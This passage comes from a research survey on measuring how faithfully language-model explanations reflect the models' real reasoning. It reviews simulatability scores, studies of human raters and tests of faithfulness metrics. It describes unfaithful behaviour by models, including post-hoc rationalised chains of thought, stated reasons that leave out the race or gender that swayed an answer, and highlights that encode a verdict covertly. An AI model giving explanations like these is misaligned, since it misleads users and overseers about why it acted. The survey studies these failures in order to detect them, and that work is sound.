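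On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision averaged about 80%. GPT-4 scored 81% with chains of thought and 84% with explanations written after the answer, and GPT-3.5 scored 77% with both. When the models had to justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects very bad explanations.

Chen and colleagues also had people rate plausibility. They compared four explanations of each question, two from each model, and found a correlation of only 0.012 between plausibility and precision. Plausibility ratings from different annotators had a correlation of 0.388, so Chen and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain the result. Precision is noisy too, because each score is based on only about six forecasts. But even if its reliability were as low as 0.2, the highest correlation we could expect to observe would be √(0.388 × 0.2) ≈ 0.28, well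 above 0.012, so the relationship is probably weak. This is better evidence than user ratings alone that a more convincing explanation is not necessarily more informative about the model.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends counterfactual simulatability to longer texts. The observer predicts a set of possible outputs, and precision is how often the real output falls within that set. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that precision doesn't account for how well observers would have predicted the output without the explanation. They also object to questions whose answers depend on knowledge the explanation doesn't provide. For example, if a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, its answer on whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill depends on the weight it assigns to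 the bill.

### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues wanted a test that would still work on models that ignore planted hints. They evaluated 18 models, including the leading ones of early 2026, on decisions with two answers. For example, the models predicted whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave, and chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable car crash.

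For six of the seven datasets, the related inputs were other records from the same dataset (the employee records were synthetic). The researchers grouped numbers such as age into bands, then paired each record with another that differed in at most two features. They also made sure the records near each case included both outcomes. For the seventh dataset, on car crashes, they generated scenarios and paired those with the same types of people in different numbers. There were 7,000 pairs in total.

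Five language models acted as predictors, including four of the 18 tested models. Each first saw the original case, the tested model's answer and the related case, and forecast the answer to the related case. It then made a second forecast with the explanation as well. If A is the share of correct forecasts, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is:

NSG = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

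For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so the NSG is 9.55 / 27.50 = 34.7%. On net, the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

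NSG measures how much an explanation improves predictions of a model's behaviour, so an accurate explanation of a decision that everyone expected would score zero. This matters if developers train models for simulatability, as *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) proposes. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model to follow its own stated rules raised the accuracy of predictions made without any explanation from 73.0% to 78.5%. This lowered the NSG because it left less for the explanations to add.

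The predictors' biases also affect the score. Without explanations, they predicted too often that the answer would change. Qwen3-32B predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 20.4% when it had the explanation. Mayne and colleagues interpret this drop as explanations correcting a bias. But an explanation that argues for the original answer could reduce the bias just by making that answer seem more secure, even if it described the model's criteria badly. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias and also gained less from explanations. Their figures imply an NSG of about 24%, compared with 33% to 36% for the other three, although these two made fewer predictions.

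### Explanations written by another model

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

In one pair, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low pay and entry-level position, given her age and degree. For the related employee, who had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors forecast both answers correctly when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

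The difference was much smaller on average:

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Every difference is statistically significant, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They add that this knowledge need not come from introspection, because a model might have learned facts about its own behaviour during training. However, explanations from other model families achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. Predictors are already right about 72% of the time, and using a model's own explanation instead of another family's adds roughly one correct prediction per hundred.

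The part of the gain that carries over to other models may still come from faithful explanations, because two models that give the same answer often rely on the same facts, and one explanation can then describe both. But it may also come from information about the task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested models that answered questions about a passage of text. Chains of thought from a Llama model raised a predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points for that model's answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers. In one example, a chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The predictor then correctly forecast that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. The same fact would help someone predict how any careful reader would answer.

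### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 12.9% for the smallest Gemma model. For the most capable models it was about 7%, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures don't show how often explanations caused the errors, because Mayne and colleagues don't report how often all five predictors were wrong without them.

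One of these explanations concerned a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Its first explanation had not mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar explanation.

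The principle about swerving clearly did not determine both answers, but it is less certain that gender did, because each model answered each version only once. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily", and two arbitrary choices could produce the same pattern. Running both versions many times would distinguish a preference from chance. Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions for two other models and found that randomness accounted for less than half of the gap to a perfect score. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%, but the measured figure was 35.6%.

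### Model predictors and human readers

Explanations that help a language model predict behaviour may not help a person do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people forecast GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct forecasts in 700, which could be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may come from considering the same question twice. Some participants abandoned a correct forecast because of a persuasive detail that did not determine GPT-4's answer.

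Language models gained far more in the same study, about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, averaged over the three models being explained. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random yes/no answers. People's accuracy fell by two points on one set of follow-up questions and rose by six on another.

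However, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human observers about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.49 versus 0.50). Those observers had passed a qualifying test and were told to judge what the explanation logically implied, so ordinary readers may approach an explanation differently. Sun uses a trained model to approximate how useful explanations are to people, citing earlier work that found the two were correlated. Such a correlation could justify using a model to rank types of explanation, but it would not show how much any of them helps a person.

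Explanations can also have little effect on a model's predictions. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's labels. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Predictors that saw only the task description and class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores little. For the class "dentist", one method listed words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the class, but predictors scored 71.2% with either explanation. The predictors were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

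### Leaked answers

An explanation that ends "so the review is positive" lets an observer predict the model's answer without learning why the model gave it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for this by separating explanations that give away the answer from those that don't, then averaging the gain in prediction accuracy within each group and weighting the two averages equally. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that this correction may fail if most explanations give away the answer.

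Asking about a related input avoids the simplest kind of leak, because the model's answer may be different there, but some shortcuts remain. To stop predictors from solving the task themselves, researchers sometimes replace class names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues did this and tested a trivial explanation that only gave the real class name, revealing, for example, that "Class 1" meant "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and using tasks that predictors cannot easily solve from general knowledge.

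### Correct forecasts from a false explanation

A false explanation can produce correct predictions when the stated reason and the real one usually occur together. Suppose ten applicants resemble the one who received the "low income" letter but earn more. The model approves the eight who live in other postcodes and refuses the two who live in the rejected postcode. A reader who believes the letter will predict ten approvals and be right about eight, a precision of 80%.

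Changing a single feature, such as income, can show that an explanation is misleading. Mayne and colleagues avoid relying on single changes because these can produce impossible records, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Their method compares pairs of realistic records, but these can differ in several features, so a pair may not show which one mattered. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white manager who had never married earned over $50,000, and that a Black, divorced manager with otherwise the same profile did not. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out at least one feature that affected the prediction, but the pair doesn't show which.

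An explanation can also be faithful but useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a complete list of a model's weights, which is perfectly faithful but which a person could not use to forecast anything. Simulatability is therefore evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the observer can use the explanation, and that the stated reason and its rivals would lead to different outputs on the related inputs.

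### From the average to one explanation

A positive average can hide failures on particular tasks. On the car crash task, one Gemma model had an NSG of −30.4%, so predictors did worse with its explanations than without them. A high average also does not show whether a particular explanation is misleading. The model's stated confidence is a partial guide. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised forecasting accuracy by 16.8 points when it reported high confidence and by 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence.

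A more direct solution is to test each explanation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system in which a language model explains the decisions of a separate game-playing program. The system splits a draft explanation into claims, tests them by changing the game situation, and removes or rewrites those that the program's behaviour contradicts. An evaluator then uses the final explanation to predict what the program will do in other altered situations. Explanations from a language model without this checking scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions based on them were correct. With checking, 46% were correct.

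## Whether human judgement can validate a faithfulness metric

The easiest way to check a faithfulness metric would be to have people label explanations as faithful or unfaithful, and see whether the metric agrees with them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this cannot work:

1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person has to know how the model reached its output.
2. Readers don't know this. If they did, they wouldn't need the explanation.
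3. What readers can judge is how well the explanation fits their own idea of good reasoning.
4. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility and cannot validate a faithfulness metric.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject labels that people prepare in advance, such as words marked as justifying the correct answer. A faithfulness metric also has to work when the model is wrong, and evidence marked for the right answer doesn't show the model's reasons for a wrong one. They conclude that "human judgement should not be involved in evaluation for faithfulness", which is broader than the argument supports.

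### Rejecting an explanation without knowing the true one

Rejecting an explanation takes less knowledge than confirming one. Suppose the applicant whose letter cites "low income" learns that the lender also refused a neighbour with twice the income and an otherwise identical record. The applicant has good reason to doubt the letter, even without knowing that the postcode caused the refusal.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of opposite questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and no to the second in 126 of 200. In the published example, it justified the first answer by noting that India is in the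 northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It justified the second by arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks coherent alone, but a model that relied on hemispheres would have answered yes to the second question.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if a model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The share of the 4,834 pairs counted as unfaithful ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also read the responses to 227 of the flagged pairs and considered the vast majority unfaithful too.

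In a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs across eight models, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Rewording a question might make a model recall different facts and report them accurately, but that cannot explain these pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

Readers can therefore learn something about how a model reached its output by seeing how it behaves on other inputs, but they don't see this when they rate one explanation at a time.

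### Bad reasoning, accurately reported

A single text can also contain signs of unfaithfulness, such as the skipped steps and contradictions that annotators look for in *FaithCoT-Bench*. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that calculates the longest side of a right triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, without comment. If the other sides are 5 and 12, the written calculation gives a perimeter of 33, but the model answers 30, so a careful reader can tell that something else produced the answer.

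Other errors in an explanation don't show that it is unfaithful. Suppose a model finds the longest side of a right triangle by adding the other two, writes "5 + 12 = 17, so the perimeter is 34", and answers 34. For sides of 8 and 15 it answers 46, as the same rule predicts, when the correct perimeter is 40. The model's explanation accurately reports its bad reasoning. Another model might remember the correct answer to the first problem, 30, from its training data, but write out a flawless calculation that played no part in producing that answer.

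| Written calculation of the longest side | Answer | What produced the answer | Sound reasoning? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, then 13 without comment | 30 | An unwritten correction | No | No |
| 5 + 12 = 17 | 34 | The written addition | No | Yes |
| √(5² + 12²) = 13 | 30 | Memory | Yes | No |

A rater who treats errors as signs of unfaithfulness would be right about only one of the three texts, the one with the contradiction. A metric validated against such labels could score well by detecting contradictions, even if it missed every fabrication that contains no errors.

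An error is better evidence of unfaithfulness when the written steps could not have led to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues applied this idea to 215 competition mathematics problems whose answers are hard to guess, and examined only solutions with correct answers. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which an equation has solutions in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" and correctly concluded that only n = 1 works. The written steps do not show how the model reached this answer, whether it guessed or worked out the rest without writing it down.

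The researchers also found that the strongest models classified their own steps as illogical when asked separately, and they suggest that the models were aware of the errors. This is weaker evidence, because people can also miss a mistake while writing and notice it when they reread.

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it is both procedurally correct and accurate about the decision process. By that definition, the report of the wrong addition is unfaithful, and a mathematics teacher could identify it as such. But they also write that a flawed explanation "might actually reflect the model's strategy". Separating correctness from accuracy about the process is useful because the report of the wrong addition is the only one of the three texts that a developer could use to find what to fix.

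### Fit with the reader's expectations

Herman (2017) had already warned, in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, that human evaluation can favour explanations that share users' misunderstanding of a problem. This bias can grow as researchers imitate the methods that scored well. Herman presents no experiment, but Palod and colleagues' participants gave high ratings to another model's arguments, which fits the warning.

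*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which followed their paper arguing against raters, illustrates the danger with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and would classify it as positive if the film were about Hawaii. People avoid giving a country as a reason, so a system trained to imitate human highlights marks "disappointed" instead. Raters would probably prefer that highlight, which would hide the model's prejudice.

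If plausible explanations were usually faithful, researchers could still use plausibility ratings as a proxy for faithfulness, much as doctors use temperature as a sign of infection. But to find out whether plausible explanations are usually faithful, they would need a measure of faithfulness that they had already validated without those ratings.

### What an explanation claims

Someone has to decide what an explanation means before anyone can test whether it is accurate. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a highlighted word does not express a definite claim. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) similarly argues that evidence about a model has "no inherent meaning" until someone interprets it. On this view, evaluation cannot exclude people entirely, because their interpretation determines what is being tested.

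Jacovi and Goldberg reach this view by examining systems with two parts, a selector that picks words from a text and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably used nothing else. But a reader may take the highlight to mean any of several things:

- The marked words were enough for the decision.
- The system chose them before it decided.
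- They include everything that informed the decision.
- They support a decision that the system had already made.

The design guarantees none of these. The selector could reach a verdict from the whole text and encode it in its choice of words to highlight, for example by marking words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The predictor would still use only the highlight, but a reader would be wrong to think the meaning of the words mattered.

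To test whether the positions of the highlighted words could encode the verdict, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model on the positions alone. For one system, this model predicted the verdicts on film reviews with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this does not prove the system's own predictor used the positions. They propose "aligned faithfulness" as the goal, which requires an explanation to describe the model's process accurately and to match what readers take it to mean.

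Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, go further and define an explanation as successful if further observations of the model do not contradict what the reader came to believe from it. They regard faithfulness as helpful but not necessary. In their example, a self-driving car crashes after misreading a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h because debris is covering the camera. Someone told only about the misread sign might blame the software and expect the same error with a clean camera. The statement about the sign is true, but a test with a clean camera would contradict that belief.

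How a reader interprets an explanation determines what to test, but not the result of the test. Suppose a lender's model lowers an applicant's score slightly because of their income, but not enough to change the decision, and the rejection letter cites "low income". The applicant thinks this means a higher income would have secured the loan, while a lawyer thinks it means only that income lowered the score. Rerunning the model with a higher income would show that the lawyer's interpretation is true and the applicant's is false. An explanation as explicit as "5 + 12 = 17" leaves readers less to interpret.

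A test that involves no readers also has a weakness, because an explanation could pass it even if no person could understand the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component describes a model's internal activity in words and another reconstructs the activity from the description. The reconstruction could succeed even if the description were in a private code.

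### Opinions, interpretations and checkable tasks

People can help test faithfulness by giving an opinion, saying what they think an explanation claims, or performing a task with a checkable answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument rules out using opinions. A rating from one to five is a good measure of perceived faithfulness, but it cannot show that a faithfulness metric is correct.

The argument does not rule out using people's interpretations of an explanation, because they don't need to know how a model works to report what they understood. Researchers could ask applicants what the letter leads them to expect if they reapply with a higher income, then run the model to see whether it behaves that way.

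Whether people's performance on a task can validate a faithfulness metric depends on what counts as a correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its answers. Success at the user's own task is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. But the same paper lists a simulatability test among the existing tests of faithfulness. In that test the correct answer comes from the model, as it does in the test by Levy and colleagues, where participants predicted which deletion would change a model's next sentence.

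*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a general reason for treating opinions and predictions differently. A check must be able to refute the explanation, so it should rest on something the explanation cannot influence. A persuasive explanation can change a reader's opinion of it, but not what the model does with the next input.

### Raters who agree and are wrong

Researchers who use human labels usually report how well the annotators agreed, and *FaithCoT-Bench* presents high agreement as evidence that its labels are trustworthy. Agreement shows that labels are reliable, meaning that another rater would probably give the same ones. But raters can agree on labels that are not valid, meaning that the labels don't measure faithfulness.

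Suppose a lender's model refuses ten applicants because of their postcodes. Five of the refusal letters give the postcode as the reason, and five give low income. Two people without access to the model independently label each letter as faithful or unfaithful. Anna calls all the income letters faithful and all the postcode letters unfaithful. Ben gives the same labels, except that he calls one postcode letter faithful. They agree on nine of the ten letters, which gives a kappa of 0.8, high by the usual standards. Yet Anna is wrong about all ten letters and Ben is wrong about nine.

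Validation against these labels would select the wrong metric. A metric that changes the factor that each letter names and reruns the model would correctly score every postcode letter above every income letter. Its AUROC against Anna's labels would be 0, the worst possible, while a metric that measured only how ordinary a reason sounds could score 1.

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that comes from shared assumptions, such as the belief that lenders care about income. Adding raters does not help either. As a simple model, suppose that each rating is

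rating = a·F + b·P + e

where F is the explanation's faithfulness, P is its plausibility and e is the rater's individual error. Averaging over n independent raters divides the variance of e by n, but leaves a and b unchanged. If raters have no access to the model's process, a is close to zero, and a larger panel only measures plausibility more precisely. Something similar may have happened in Levy and colleagues' study, where even widely shared answers were usually wrong.

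Low agreement between annotators is a sign that their labels are noisy. High agreement is stronger evidence that the labels are correct when annotators can check their answers, for example by looking up whether a statement is true. To check whether an explanation is faithful, they would need to see how the model responds to other inputs, or to judge explanations of a model whose reasons the researchers already know.

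## How faithfulness metrics are validated

A valid faithfulness metric should score the more faithful of two explanations higher. To test this, researchers need pairs in which they already know which explanation is more faithful. Nobody can see a model's true reasons, so they establish this indirectly. Some pair real highlights of the input with random ones. Others edit a model so that they know what it bases its answer on, or have experts label a model's explanations. Researchers can also check whether different metrics agree, which doesn't require pairs. Each approach relies on an assumption that may be false, and a metric that does well on one test can do badly on another.

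### Real highlights against random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced diagnosticity as a score for metrics:

D(F) = P(metric F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Here u and v are two explanations of the same output. u comes from an established highlight method, such as LIME or gradients, while v gives every word a random importance between 0 and 1. A random highlight contains no information about the model, so they assumed that u was very likely to be more faithful.

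Suppose a metric scores 100 such pairs and gets 55 right, 20 tied and 25 wrong. If a tie counts as half, then:

D = (55 + 0.5 × 20) / 100 = 0.65

A metric that scored explanations at random, or gave them all the same score, would get 0.5. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.08, so this metric is probably better than chance. Chan and colleagues gave no credit for ties, so this metric would score 0.55 under their rule.

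They tested six metrics on film reviews and news articles, using BERT and an older type of neural network called a CNN, with 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. These are the averages over three datasets:

| Metric | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Correlation of importance with the score as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
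| Correlation of importance with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last row shows how much the treatment of ties matters. Removing one word seldom changes the predicted class, so most pairs tie, and the metric is uninformative on them rather than wrong. With half credit for ties, the 8.1% could have been as high as 54%.

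Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five model runs per highlight. The two correlation metrics need one run per word, an average of 193 runs for the longer film reviews.

Some pairs may be in the wrong order, because a highlight method can do worse than chance on a particular text. Chan and colleagues prove that if the share of such pairs is below ε, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε. For example, if 10% of the pairs were reversed, a metric that orders 80% of all pairs correctly would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 instead of 0.80. So the order of two metrics is uncertain when their scores differ by less than 2ε. Comprehensiveness scored 3.1 points higher than sufficiency on BERT and 0.4 points higher on the CNN, so reversing 2% of the pairs could account for either gap. The real share may be higher, since Basu and Chakraborty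 found that many gradient highlights had no advantage over random words.

Even with perfect labels, checking that a metric can distinguish a method's highlights from random ones would be a weak test. Developers need to choose between real methods, and a metric that passes this test may still be unable to distinguish between them. Chan and colleagues compared two metrics that had both passed it comfortably, using four methods' highlights of the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME's highlight last, while the share of words removed before the predicted class changes ranked it first.

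A metric can also get a high diagnosticity without measuring faithfulness. Highlight methods tend to pick out emotional words in a review, such as "amazingly", and random scores do not, so a metric that just rewarded emotional words could do well. The test is also partly circular, because one of the methods that supplied the "faithful" highlights deletes each word in turn and records the drop in the model's score, which is almost the same calculation as comprehensiveness.

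### Two models with different reasons

Although random scores make a usable highlight, random text does not make a usable written explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava instead create two models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, two lenders' models might both refuse an applicant, one because of the postcode and the other because of debts. The explanation "postcode" would be equally convincing for both models but faithful only to the first.

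Their method, Causal Diagnosticity, works as follows:

1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Make two versions of a language model. Give one the false fact that Rihanna is a lawyer and the other the false fact that she is a researcher. Both should now answer no.
3. Write an explanation to match each version, such as "No, Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer."
4. Apply the metric to the lawyer version, once with each explanation.
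5. Count 1 if the lawyer explanation scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, then average over all the questions.

They built four tasks in this way:

| Task | Example question | What the two versions are told | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a lawyer, or she is a researcher | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to what? | Paris is the capital of France, or Lyon is and Paris is only a city there | France |
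| Counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | The dog is an animal, or the dog is a fruit and the apple an animal | 2 |
| Multi-step reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | Baldwin has 4, or Baldwin has 3 | No |

In the analogy task, Paris is a city in France in both versions, so an explanation that mentions only this fact could be faithful to either. Only the version with the changed capital therefore allows a clear comparison.

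Zaman and Srivastava tested six metrics, one of them in two forms. For the tests that damage a chain of thought, they measured the drop in the probability of the model's answer instead of recording only whether the answer changed. The filler test, for example, replaces the explanation with dots and treats a larger drop as a sign of faithfulness. The paraphrase test treats a smaller drop as a sign of faithfulness, because rewording the explanation should not change the answer. Each cell below gives the result for the Qwen model (7 billion parameters), then the Gemma model (9 billion). The last column averages the six scores outside the analogy task.

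| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step | Average without analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Truncation | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.63 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 | 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.52 |
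| Mistake | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.48 |

Only the filler test did significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. Most of the other metrics scored close to 0.5 on most tasks.

The result for simulatability is of little use for judging tests in which observers predict answers to related questions, because here a small language model predicts the original answer. Both explanations support that answer, so they nearly always tie. An earlier version of the study gave no credit for ties, which mostly explains why simulatability scored only between 0.005 and 0.077.

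Ties also explain why it matters so much whether a test gives a graded score or a yes-or-no verdict. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler test scored 0.83 when it used the drop in probability and exactly 0.50 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. Later studies have still used the yes-or-no form. Zaman and Srivastava themselves used it in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* on chains that had failed the planted-hint test. *CASE* (2026), which describes a method for training models to write more faithful chains, reports the share of 500 answers that change when dots replace the chain. Such a share could still be informative as an average, but the graded score's good results aren't evidence that it is.

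### Whether the edited models reason from the edit

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made each edit by adding a sentence to the prompt that presented the new fact and asked the model to use it, without changing the model's weights. The method assumes that the model then bases its answer on that sentence. In the fact-checking task, the answer "no" is some evidence that it did, because a model that did not use the edit should answer that Rihanna is a singer. The other tasks lack this check. For example, a model that did not use the edit would still complete the analogy with "France".

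To check the edits, they measured how predictable the two explanations were under each version of the model. A successful edit should make the matching explanation more predictable. This was true for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the new facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. They therefore call the analogy results unreliable. The check is also fairly easy to pass, because text that repeats a sentence from the prompt will be predictable whether or not the model uses that sentence to answer.

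The filler test's high score has a similar weakness. Let ẑ be the probability of the model's answer with an explanation in place, and let ẑ(dots) be the probability after dots replace it. If one set of dots replaces the whole explanation, both explanations leave the same text behind. As long as the answer is also the same, the difference between their scores is:

(ẑ(own) − ẑ(dots)) − (ẑ(other) − ẑ(dots)) = ẑ(own) − ẑ(other)

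The dots cancel out, so the metric gives a higher score to whichever explanation makes the model more confident. A metric that measured only this confidence would have the same diagnosticity. With "Rihanna is a lawyer" in the prompt, an explanation that calls her a lawyer will usually make the model more confident than one that contradicts the prompt. The main experiments replaced each character with dots, so the filler differed in length, but using a single set of dots gave equal or better results. The filler test is therefore good at detecting whether an explanation agrees with the prompt. This doesn't show that it could detect a reason that isn't in the prompt, such as a bias against a postcode that a lender's model has learned.

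Two further experiments strengthen this doubt. The first used MEMIT, a method that writes a new fact into the model's weights. MEMIT's edits worked better than the prompt edits on the counting and analogy tasks. The filler test's score fell from 0.63 to 0.50 on counting but rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on the analogy. It also fell to 0.50 on fact-checking, but that result is hard to interpret because MEMIT's edits often failed there. In the second experiment, Qwen wrote its own explanations. The filler test scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks, and the paraphrase test ranked first overall. However, Qwen often failed to mention the edited fact on the analogy and counting tasks, and without that fact neither explanation is clearly the faithful one.

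Larger models did not give clearer results. The filler test's score on the analogy task fell from 0.93 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.36 with the 32-billion model and 0.22 with the 72-billion model, even though the edits seemed to become more reliable with size. On counting, the paraphrase test scored 0.12 and 0.14 with the two larger models, far enough below 0.5 to show that it consistently ranked the wrong explanation higher.

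The method also cannot assess some important metrics. Because it supplies the explanations, it excludes tests in which the model writes a new explanation after a change to the question, such as tests that plant hints in the question.

### Expert labels

Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled the chains of thought in *FaithCoT-Bench*, which contains 1,183 chains by four models answering questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Each specialist first labelled every chain independently. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, cross-checked each other's labels, and discarded the cases they could not resolve. The final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. Discussion and discarding both raise agreement, so these figures don't show how often two experts would reach the same verdict on their own.

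The researchers accept that a model's internal reasoning cannot be observed, so the labels depend on visible signs in the text. Skipped steps were the most common sign, at 24% of the total. An invented chain of reasoning without errors would show none of these signs, as with the remembered answer to the triangle problem.

One example is a question about an ethnic group whose people love dancing. The model goes through four options in order, finds two that link the Irish with dancing, and picks one of them. The correct option was that there is no ethnic group in which everyone loves dancing. The annotators marked the reasoning chain as unfaithful because it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". The argument is poor, but it doesn't show that the model chose its answer before writing the chain. Testing that would require changing the chain or the question and running the model again.

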